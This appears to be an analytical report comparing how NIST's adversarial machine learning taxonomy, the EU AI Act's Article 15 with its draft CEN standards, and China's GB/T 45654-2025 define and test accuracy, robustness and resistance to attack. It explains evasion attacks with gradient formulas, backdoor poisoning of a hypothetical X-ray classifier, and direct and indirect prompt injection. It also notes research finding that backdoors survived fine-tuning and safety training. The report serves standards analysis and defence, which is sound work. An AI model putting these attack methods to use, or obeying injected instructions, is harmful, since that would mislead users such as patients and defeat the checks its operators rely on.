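# Accuracy and adversarial robustness requirements in US, EU and Chinese AI standards

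## The documents compared and the basic ideas behind them

Technical standards for artificial intelligence set out how developers should build, describe and test AI systems. Public authorities and standards bodies in the United States, the European Union and China have each written texts that address the accuracy and robustness of these systems. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a system's outputs match what people take to be correct. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs or conditions differ from those its developers expected. The texts may share little beyond these terms, or they may also share methods, in which case a test report written for one authority would be meaningful to another.

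### Two systems and what can go wrong with them

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" would be predictive AI, while a chatbot that answers the public's questions and can look things up on the web would be generative AI.

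Accuracy is easy to measure for the classifier. The developers set aside 1,000 X-rays that radiologists have already labelled, run the classifier on them and count the matches. If 950 match, accuracy is 95%. Measuring it is harder for the chatbot. A question about the boiling point of water has one right answer, but a request for help with a letter to a landlord has many acceptable ones. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as wrong, and testers who decide differently can give the same chatbot different scores.

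The classifier's 95% figure holds for X-rays like those in the test. It may drop in a hospital whose scanners are a different make and produce darker images, even if nobody has attacked the system. The chatbot has the same problem with a dialect that was rare in its training data. Robustness is the ability to keep working well despite unfamiliar inputs like these, broken sensors or failing servers. Adversarial robustness is the same ability when someone causes the problem on purpose. Resilience is a related idea, meaning the ability to withstand a fault or attack and return to normal operation.

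The best-studied deliberate attack is evasion. The attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes the input. Let $x$ be an X-ray, $y$ its correct label and $L$ a measure of the model's error on that pair. For every pixel the attacker works out whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the error, then nudges each pixel in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

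The number $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel's brightness may change. On a scale from 0 to 255, a radiologist would probably not notice an $\varepsilon$ of 2, but changes that small across many thousands of pixels can together change the model's diagnosis. The altered picture $x'$ is called an adversarial example.

That calculation needs the model's internal parameters, which only a white-box attacker has. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, and has to either send in many slightly different pictures and see how the outputs change, or build a substitute model and attack that, hoping the same attack will work on the original. A classifier can therefore withstand a poorly informed attacker but fail immediately against a well-informed one, so a robustness score is of little use unless the tester states what the attacker was assumed to know.

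Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Someone who can slip pictures into the training set might add a small mark to the corner of a few hundred pneumonia X-rays and label them healthy. The model learns that the mark means "healthy". Its score on ordinary test pictures hardly changes, so an accuracy test on them will not expose the problem. The attacker can also tamper with a ready-made model that the developers download and build on. Chatbots are exposed to both attacks because their developers train them on text from the open web and often start from another developer's model.

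Prompt injection affects the chatbot but has no real counterpart in the classifier, which takes no instructions. A chatbot receives its instructions and the material it has to read as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A user may type an instruction to ignore the operator's rules. A more difficult case arises when a third party hides an instruction in a web page, and the chatbot follows it after opening the page to help an innocent user.

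### Three bodies and their texts

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its main text in this comparison is a taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies and names the attacks on machine learning systems and the defences against them. Researchers from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute wrote it, and compliance is voluntary. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor (Hamin, 2026) with the same title and a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026. The taxonomy's stated purpose is to give other standards and future practice guides a common language. The March 2025 edition remains the completed one until NIST finishes the draft.

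Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those in certain sensitive uses or regulated products. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, work out the technical detail. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the two organisations set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked it for standards in ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity listed separately. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the law.

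The Chinese text is GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, developed it from a technical document it published in February 2024. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but the government's filing and registration procedure for such services relies on it. An English version is available as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The requirements cover training data, models and safety measures. They mainly target services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice means chatbots and content generators open to the public.

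The Chinese word *ānquán*, which appears throughout the Chinese standard, can mean either "safety" or "security". TC260's own English title uses "security", but CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they read the standard as mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. If they are right, resistance to attackers was not its main purpose.

| Text | Date | Status in early December 2026 | AI covered | Legal force |
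|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | March 2025 | Final; successor in draft since 9 November 2026 | Predictive and generative AI | Voluntary reference |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Published July 2024, amended July 2026 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | Binding law |
| prEN 18229-4, Accuracy | Project begun August 2026 | No public draft | AI systems in any sector | None yet |
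| prEN 18229-5, Robustness | Project begun August 2026 | No public draft | AI systems | None yet |
| prEN 18282, Cybersecurity | Draft of May 2026 | Public enquiry over; no published result | High-risk AI systems | None yet |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect 1 November 2025 | In effect | Public generative AI services | Recommended, but used in official filing |

Article 15 has two starting dates because the AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed both dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of the standards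 as one reason.

### How the European drafts changed shape

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The Commission renewed the request in June 2025. The European Parliament gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a JTC 21 presentation in the files of the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. Both dates have passed, and the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are still unfinished.

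JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a broader document, the AI trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229). ("prEN" marks a European standard still in draft.) StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for volunteer experts, lists logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as topics the framework was to cover, each a separate item in the Commission's request. By May 2025 the committee had split the framework into two parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project register, places accuracy and robustness in Part 2.

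A working group writes the draft, and the committee's members comment on it. The Commission then reviews the text before it goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments from their own countries and vote. The working group settles the comments, and normally a second, formal vote follows before publication. In October 2025 the technical boards of both organisations tried to speed up this process. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, agreed to skip the formal vote wherever the enquiry went well, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

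The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes how the joint accuracy and robustness draft progressed that winter. The editor circulated a revised version in December 2025. Members had until 27 January to request a review of the editor's decisions, and the working group considered those requests on 28 and 30 January. The final version was due to go to the Commission in February 2026.

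The numbering of the parts then changed. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that the Serbian standards body registered a new Part 3 on 11 March, covering both transparency and human oversight. By July, these two topics had separate parts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness. Both topics returned on 4 August, when DIN opened projects for Part 4, Accuracy, and Part 5, Robustness.

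None of these registers gives a reason for the change. Separate parts do match the Commission's request, which always treated accuracy and robustness as two items, and they let work on less contested subjects go ahead. The logging part went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German public could comment on the human oversight part until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Accuracy and robustness seemed nearly ready in February but are now furthest behind, and the German entries for Parts 4 and 5 still list no draft.

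Because of the reshuffle, "prEN 18229-2" means the accuracy and robustness draft in a text from early 2026 but the transparency draft in one from July 2026. The German entry for Part 2 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency, and offers a draft dated January 2027. The abstract matches JTC 21's current plan, so the title is most likely a leftover, and anyone who buys the draft for accuracy requirements would probably receive the wrong document.

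A separate working group prepared the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, which covers the attacks from the examples above, including poisoning and evasion, and supports the fifth paragraph of Article 15. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 27 August 2025 as the deadline for sending the draft to enquiry. It went on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The Serbian entry, ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 6 July as the closing date of the enquiry. No result has appeared in the public registers since then, and the catalogue still shows the draft at the enquiry stage, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027.

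It is hard to say how far to trust that forecast. Only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed the whole process so far. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 without enough support, by either the number of countries in favour or their population, and ETUC counted 1,288 comments. The drafters revised it, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, less than nine months after the failed enquiry. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would reach the Official Journal around the end of March 2027, well before Article 15 applies to anyone.

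Parts 4 and 5 have much less time to spare. An enquiry takes two months and the steps after it take nearly nine, so both drafts would have to enter enquiry by about mid-January 2027 to be citable on 2 December 2027. The experts can build on the joint draft, which had already been through a full round of committee comments. Even so, some providers of high-risk systems may well have to meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements before there is a harmonised standard to follow.

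### What is open to readers, and what a gap can mean

Anyone can read the NIST taxonomy, the AI Act and the Chinese standard in full, the last in the original or in CSET's translation, but only parts of the European drafts are freely available. The free sample of prEN 18282 contains the introduction, the scope, the full table of contents and some of the definitions. The requirements are in the paid version, which DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists from 149.80 euros. For Part 4, the public has only a two-sentence abstract, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to the abstract, the document will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for accuracy, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. The abstract for the transparency part is identical apart from one word.

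JTC 21's rules keep work in progress confidential, and this secrecy has drawn official criticism. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman noted during an inquiry into JTC 21 that the Court took no position on the agendas, minutes and participant lists from their drafting. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to seek more openness from the standards organisations (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

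A table of contents is weak evidence of what a standard requires. Clause 11.5.4 of prEN 18282 is titled "Attacker knowledge assumptions". It could require testing against a white-box attacker, or it could only require testers to record the assumption they chose. The difference could mean months of work for a provider. Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is less than a page long, since the next clause begins on the same page, but we cannot tell from the table of contents whether it contains any numbers.

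Even in the texts that are publicly available in full, a missing requirement should be interpreted carefully, because the three frameworks consist of different kinds of document. NIST's is a taxonomy, which wouldn't be expected to set a pass mark, so the lack of one doesn't imply leniency. Article 15 is a few paragraphs of law, written in the expectation that engineers would supply the measurements later. GB/T 45654-2025 comes closest to a test specification, but it covers only one kind of product.

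These scopes overlap little, as the two example systems show. NIST's taxonomy covers both the X-ray classifier and the chatbot. The Chinese standard does not cover the classifier, because TC260 wrote it for services that generate content. Article 15 can apply to the classifier as a medical product, but it usually will not apply to a general-purpose public chatbot. A company that sold one language model as a public assistant in China and as a tool for screening job applicants in Europe would have to deal with both the Chinese standard and Article 15, each for a different use of the model.

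## How each framework defines accuracy, robustness and resilience

Suppose the X-ray classifier scores 95% in the hospital where its developers tested it and 92% in a hospital with darker images. Whether it counts as robust depends on the definition. NIST formally defines accuracy, robustness and resilience, while EU law requires all three without defining them. The Chinese standard explains accuracy only inside a requirement and has no entry for robustness or resilience.

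### The American definitions

The American definitions are in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST took them from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Accuracy means how close results come to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". In practice, results are mostly compared with accepted values. Nobody knows for certain which of the 1,000 test patients had pneumonia, so the classifier's 95% is its rate of agreement with the radiologists.

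Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST uses "generalizability" as a synonym and extends the idea to unanticipated uses, in which the system should at least minimize potential harm to people. For example, a classifier trained on adults might do this by declining to diagnose a child.

NIST defines resilience in two ways. The first definition, adapted from TS 5723, calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can maintain its functions and, where necessary, degrade "safely and gracefully". The second, a few lines later, defines resilience as the ability to return to normal after such an event. A diagnosis server that crashes and restarts within ten minutes is resilient under the second definition but arguably not under the first.

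The definition of robustness also has blanks that a tester must fill in. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, separate "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, from "robustness to what", the disturbances it has to survive. They add that the tolerable loss depends on how risky the use is. Let $m(c)$ be the system's performance under condition $c$, $c_0$ the expected condition, $C$ the set of disturbances that matter and $\tau$ the largest acceptable drop. The system is robust if

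$$m(c_0) - m(c) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

The classifier fails in the second hospital if the tolerance is two percentage points and passes if it is five. The TS 5723 definition does not specify $C$ or $\tau$, and its phrase "level of performance" does not specify $m$.

An ISO/IEC report on neural networks, TR 24029-1, has nearly the same definition, but with the words "under any circumstances". That makes $C$ everything that could happen, including a blank image, so no real system would pass. "A variety of circumstances" is too loose, since two or three conditions are already a variety. With either wording, someone has to list the conditions before the definition can be used to settle a dispute.

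In the US framework, NIST discusses robustness under "Valid and Reliable" but lists deliberate attacks such as adversarial examples and data poisoning under "Secure and Resilient", as common security concerns. Security includes resilience and also covers ways to avoid, protect against and recover from attacks.

NIST's attack taxonomy uses the words differently. Vassilev and colleagues adopt the framework's concepts of security, resilience and robustness, but in the same summary they call the ability to withstand attacks "a property often known as robustness" and cite the framework for it. They also exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their scope. In an American report, "robust" may therefore mean that a model copes with new scanners or with attackers, and the reader has to check which NIST document the writer followed.

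NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to the notice at the head of the document, so these definitions could change. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction doesn't cover accuracy, robustness or resilience, so their definitions will probably stay.

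In the bulletin announcing the November 2026 draft of the attack taxonomy, NIST (2026) writes "super intelligence" where the 2025 edition had "artificial intelligence". NIST's general topic page on AI is now also titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far beyond human ability. The bulletin otherwise repeats much of the 2025 abstract word for word, so NIST appears to have renamed the field without narrowing it, although the draft concentrates on attacks on agents. Comments are open until 18 December.

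### The EU's line between accident and attack

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The Act doesn't define these terms, so Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, infer the meanings of the last two from the article's later paragraphs. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires it to be resilient to unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Nolte and colleagues conclude that paragraph 4 covers unintentional causes and paragraph 5 deliberate ones.

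On this reading, paragraph 4 covers the second hospital's scanner, which produces dark images. Paragraph 5 covers someone who darkens images on purpose to hide a pneumonia, even if the two sets of images are identical. The Act requires resilience in both cases, but calls it robustness against accidents and cybersecurity against attackers. NIST instead treats resilience as one part of security.

The Act's recitals, which introduce and explain its articles, mostly support Nolte and colleagues. Recital 75 discusses technical robustness against errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, while Recital 76 discusses cybersecurity against malicious third parties.

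In its draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, CEN cites Recital 76 as the source of the term "cybersecurity for AI systems". The term means the activities needed to keep a system resilient against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities" who try to alter its use, behaviour or performance, or compromise its security properties.

The definition uses "malicious" where Article 15 uses "unauthorised". A researcher who probes a system without permission, in order to report its flaws, is unauthorised but hardly malicious. A radiographer who falsifies scans for money is malicious, but has legitimate access and may not count as a third party. CEN's introduction to the draft uses "unauthorized", so the drafters probably didn't intend a difference, but a provider deciding which attackers to test against could reasonably ask whether they did.

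Recital 27 supports the opposite reading, as Nolte and colleagues acknowledge. It includes resilience against people who try to alter a system for unlawful use in "technical robustness and safety". But the recital summarises ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019, before the Act existed, so it is weaker evidence about Article 15 than the two recitals that deal with the article's terms.

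Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats. Under that law, a threat can be any potentially damaging circumstance or event, including an accident. If that definition governed Article 15, a flooded server room would be a cybersecurity matter, and the distinction between the two paragraphs would be less clear. CEN's definition seems to combine the two laws. Its opening words, "activities necessary to", match the Cybersecurity Act, while its reference to malicious third parties excludes accidents.

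Other writers on the AI Act use "robustness" more loosely. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep operating as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert a system's safeguards. A footnote limits this description to adversarial robustness and refers to another part of the paper for the rest, so the apparent disagreement is mostly one of terminology. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, writes in a non-binding guide for providers that cybersecurity contributes to robustness by protecting the system against adversarial attacks, which makes such attacks a robustness problem as well.

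There is a technical case for treating adversarial and natural robustness together. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, classes adversarial examples under robustness because they generally reveal weaknesses in the model that matter even without an attack. Tamponi and colleagues report that researchers also tend to divide robustness into adversarial and natural branches. For example, a classifier that relies too heavily on brightness will make mistakes on dark images whether an attacker or poor lighting made them dark, and the same retraining might fix both problems.

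The legal distinction between accidents and attacks still makes sense for testing, because attackers deliberately look for the weakest point. It also determines which standard a provider can rely on. prEN 18282 supports only paragraph 5, so a company that follows it will still have to show separately that its system copes with faults and unfamiliar inputs.

### What the Chinese standard has instead

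GB/T 45654-2025 defines seven terms, including "service provider" and "training data", but not accuracy, robustness or resilience. TC260 took only one of the seven, "classification model", from GB/T 41867-2022, China's AI terminology standard, so any definition of robustness in that standard does not automatically apply. The terms in GB/T 25069, an information security vocabulary, do apply throughout.

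The Chinese standard treats accuracy as a requirement on the model's output. In CSET's translation, providers must use technical measures to make the output respond better to the user's intent, to bring it closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and to reduce errors. If a user asks the public chatbot for a short letter about a broken boiler and gets a faultless essay on tenancy law, nothing in the essay is inaccurate under the TS 5723 definition, but it falls short on accuracy under the Chinese standard because it isn't what the user wanted.

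"Mainstream perception" resembles the American "values accepted as being true" because both rely on agreement where nobody can check the truth directly. But the American phrase concerns the results of observations, computations or estimates, and a tester can name the people who accepted a value, such as the radiologists who accepted a label. TC260 does not specify whose perception counts as mainstream. This omission could matter a great deal for a question about recent history, though it hardly matters for one about the boiling point of water.

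The definitions of reliability differ even more. NIST defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time. GB/T 45654-2025 applies the term to content, which is reliable if it has a sensible format and a high share of valid material, and so helps the user. A chatbot that is often offline could still produce reliable content under this definition.

The word *ānquán* can mean "safety" or "security", and this causes more trouble than any of these. It occurs twice in the standard's Chinese title, where CSET's translators rendered it first as "security" ("Cybersecurity Technology") and then as "safety" ("Basic Safety Requirements"). Later in the text, they switch to "security" for audits of the development code.

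Readers who see "security" in the title would expect protection against attackers and compare the text with paragraph 5 of Article 15, while those who see "safety" would expect a service that does not produce harmful content, whether or not anyone provoked it. The text's checks for backdoors and software vulnerabilities are security measures, but its 31 listed content risks fit "safety" better because they concern what the chatbot shows the public.

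Some provisions fit either word. TC260 asks for a bank of test questions that can cause the model to produce risky outputs, and its definition applies whether an ordinary user or an attacker would ask them. Because one word covers both accidents and attacks, the Chinese drafters did not need to separate them as Article 15 does.

Even the word "safety" can mislead an American reader, because the Chinese category is broader than NIST's. NIST calls a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The Chinese category also covers "illegal and unhealthy information", which can include text that endangers none of these.

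| | NIST | EU | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness to true or accepted values | Required but undefined | No formal entry; fit with user intent, scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", with fewer errors |
| Robustness | Steady performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Required but undefined; on the main reading, resilience to accidental disturbance | No entry |
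| Resilience | Withstanding adverse events, or returning to normal after them | Required but undefined, against both accidents and attacks | No entry |
| Where deliberate attack belongs | Security and resilience in the risk framework; robustness in the attack taxonomy | Cybersecurity | *Ānquán*, together with accidents |

### The ISO and IEC vocabulary, and why the EU wrote its own standards

NIST and CEN both borrowed definitions from ISO and IEC. NIST relied on TS 5723, and CEN relied mainly on ISO/IEC 27000, the information security vocabulary. The free sample of prEN 18282 contains 13 terms from EU law and 24 others. Five of the 24 come from ISO/IEC 27000: attack, availability, confidentiality, cybersecurity incident and integrity. "Inference" comes from ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, and "data poisoning attack" from ISO/IEC 27090, a draft on security threats to AI. The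 other 17 have no stated source. The list is roughly alphabetical and the sample ends at "integrity", so any entries for resilience and robustness would appear later, in the paid text.

The American and European texts overlap most clearly on security. NIST calls a system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, and CEN defines a cybersecurity incident as something that compromises or could compromise one of these. TC260, by contrast, cites no ISO or IEC document for its seven definitions.

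ISO/IEC 27000 uses "accuracy" in another sense. It defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", meaning that information is correct and whole. The X-ray classifier would still misread one picture in twenty even if its files had perfect integrity.

Under an agreement with ISO, CEN could have adopted whole international standards, not just their definitions. The European Commission prefers international standards wherever they fit the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which CEN approved on 17 December 2023, had already done this for robustness by republishing TR 24029-1 as a European document.

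That document is a technical report, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. They more fairly criticise it for giving only an overview of assessment methods, and only for neural networks, when the Act also applies to other kinds of AI. The draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), adds statistical methods but still covers only neural networks.

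In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, the AI trustworthiness framework and a standard on risk management, because of what ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) calls "the specificities of the European context".

That phrase is vague, but the definitions of risk give it some content. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and it aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 27000 describes information security risk in terms of harm to an organisation. In prEN 18282, CEN took the definition of "risk" from the Act, but a note under "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" refers to harm to an organisation and credits ISO/IEC 27000. An attack that makes the classifier miss pneumonia hurts patients even if the provider loses nothing, so a provider that ranked attacks by its own losses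 would rank this one too low.

The Commission gives a similar reason for not relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

ISO/IEC 25059 and Article 15 also differ on robustness. Tamponi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, includes adversarial data among the threats to robustness, along with unseen data and environmental conditions. Article 15, on the main reading, puts adversarial data under cybersecurity. Each harmonised standard needs an annex that links its clauses to the law's requirements. If CEN copied the international concept unchanged into Part 5, its robustness standard would overlap with prEN 18282, and some of its clauses would fall under the law's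 cybersecurity paragraph instead of its robustness paragraph.

European guidance still relies on the international texts, however. AESIA cites ISO/IEC 25059 when it treats robustness as part of reliability. It advises providers that robustness should preserve a system's accuracy, especially on inputs outside the training and validation data but within the system's domain. This is much narrower than "any circumstances" and much easier to test. It also gives providers some control over how much they have to prove, because they can narrow the system's domain. A company that limits its classifier to adult chest X-rays from three named scanners has to show far less than one that offers to read any chest X-ray.

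## Which attacks each framework names

The definition of robustness doesn't specify which disturbances a system has to withstand. Each framework identifies some of the deliberate ones by naming attacks. NIST's index has 23 numbered attack types, Article 15(5) of the AI Act names five threats, and GB/T 45654-2025 names four kinds of attack without defining any of them.

### How NIST classifies an attack

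Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For example, an attacker might add marked pneumonia X-rays to a classifier's training set, then put the same mark on a new patient's X-ray. NIST calls this backdoor poisoning. It targets predictive AI and begins in the training stage. The attacker's goal is to violate the system's integrity by making the classifier give the diagnosis the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to know the model's parameters, but this is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and the inputs to the finished model.

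Poisoning happens at the training stage of a model's life cycle, while evasion, prompt injection and most theft of information happen once the model is in use. For generative AI, training often includes fine-tuning, in which developers, sometimes at a second company, train a general model further for a particular job. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and extra safety training.

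NIST recognises three goals for attacks on either type of AI. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely answers, for example by making the model use far more computing power than normal. An integrity attack makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, such as patient records from the training data or the model's own parameters. Security specialists would usually call this a breach of confidentiality, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning customarily use the term "privacy".

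For generative AI, NIST also includes misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system, for example to obtain harmful text. NIST classifies these attacks without specifying which uses are harmful, because developers restrict different things but attackers get past the restrictions in similar ways.

The categories overlap. Prompt injection appears in the index under all four goals. Model poisoning has separate numbers for availability, integrity and the supply chain, although the supply chain is a route into the system, not a goal. A reader who sees NISTAML.018 in a test report can tell that the attack was prompt injection, but not what the attacker's goal was.

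Capabilities are what the attacker can control or do. For predictive AI, they include control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to send queries. NIST also lists "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker can add training pictures but cannot choose their labels. For generative AI, NIST lists control of the training data and the model, the ability to send queries, and "resource control", which means control of web pages or documents that the model reads while it works.

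NIST calls prompt injection direct when the system's main user types the instructions, and indirect when a third party plants them in a resource that it controls and the model will read.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system, with a gray-box category between white-box and black-box. A gray-box attacker might know the classifier's design but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data.

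Evasion is the attack that researchers have described most precisely. NIST puts the standard version in words, and in symbols it is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

The original X-ray is $x$, the classifier is $f$, and the diagnosis the attacker wants is $t$. The perturbation $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixels, so $x+\delta$ is the altered image. The overall size of the change, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attacker seeks the smallest change that makes the classifier output $t$, for example "no pneumonia". If any wrong answer will do, the condition becomes $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The earlier formula with $\varepsilon$ instead fixed the largest permitted change and raised the error within that limit.

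### The five threats in Article 15(5)

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to take technical measures, "where appropriate", against five threats. Data poisoning manipulates the training data set, and model poisoning manipulates pre-trained components used in training. Adversarial examples, or model evasion, are inputs designed to make the model err. The Act also lists confidentiality attacks and model flaws but does not explain them.

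The list grew during the legislative process. The Commission's April 2021 draft, quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), listed only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and required measures to "prevent and control" them. The final Act adds model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, and also requires measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks.

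Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive, and some attacks are covered only if it is. With federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train one classifier together by sending model updates to a central server, so that the X-rays never leave each hospital. A dishonest hospital could send a harmful update, which NIST counts as model poisoning. This attack is hard to place under the Act's wording because the update is not a pre-trained component and the attacker may not have touched any training data. The general duty at the start of paragraph 5, to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs or performance, would probably still cover it.

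"Model flaws" is the only item in the list that is a weakness rather than an attack. Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart to the term in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but evasion works even on models that developers have built correctly. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading fits the paragraph but gives an engineer little to look for. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for language models in hiring, gives "inherent design vulnerabilities" as an example, which is not much more specific.

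Nolte and colleagues' test for the phrase "AI-specific" is more useful. A vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a system that follows rules written by people. The X-ray classifier's weakness to tiny pixel changes would normally pass this test. An administrator's stolen password would not, because the thief could use it to get into either system.

The list is also hard to apply to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the five threats concern tampering at particular points, but an attacker may get an agent to combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives examples from a survey of attacks on agents, including one in which the agent does harm using only its legitimate permissions. The objection seems right about the later steps of an attack, but less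 so about the beginning. If a hidden instruction triggers the agent's actions, that instruction is an input designed to cause a mistake, which Article 15(5) covers.

### How the European draft arranges the measures

CEN's prEN 18282 turns the Act's sentence into a procedure. Clause 7 covers identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities, Clause 8 covers identifying threats, and Clause 9 covers deciding which risks are relevant and acceptable. Under Clause 10, the provider selects and implements measures. Clause 11 covers testing.

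Clause 10 has a subclause for each of the five threats, and each subclause has headings for prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. CEN defines "detect" as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, and "control" as limiting, containing or managing their consequences over time. The definitions are in alphabetical order, and the public sample ends before the other three verbs.

The headings do not reveal the requirements, but the ordinary meanings of the words suggest how the grid might work for the poisoned X-rays:

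| Heading | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept training pictures only from known hospitals |
| Detect | Search the training set for unusual marks |
| Respond | Take the classifier out of service |
| Resolve | Remove the pictures and retrain |
| Control | Have a radiologist check every "healthy" result until the retrained model has proved itself |

If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers will be able to use an alternative, provided they justify it in the technical documentation. An informative annex also recommends organisational controls, although Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions.

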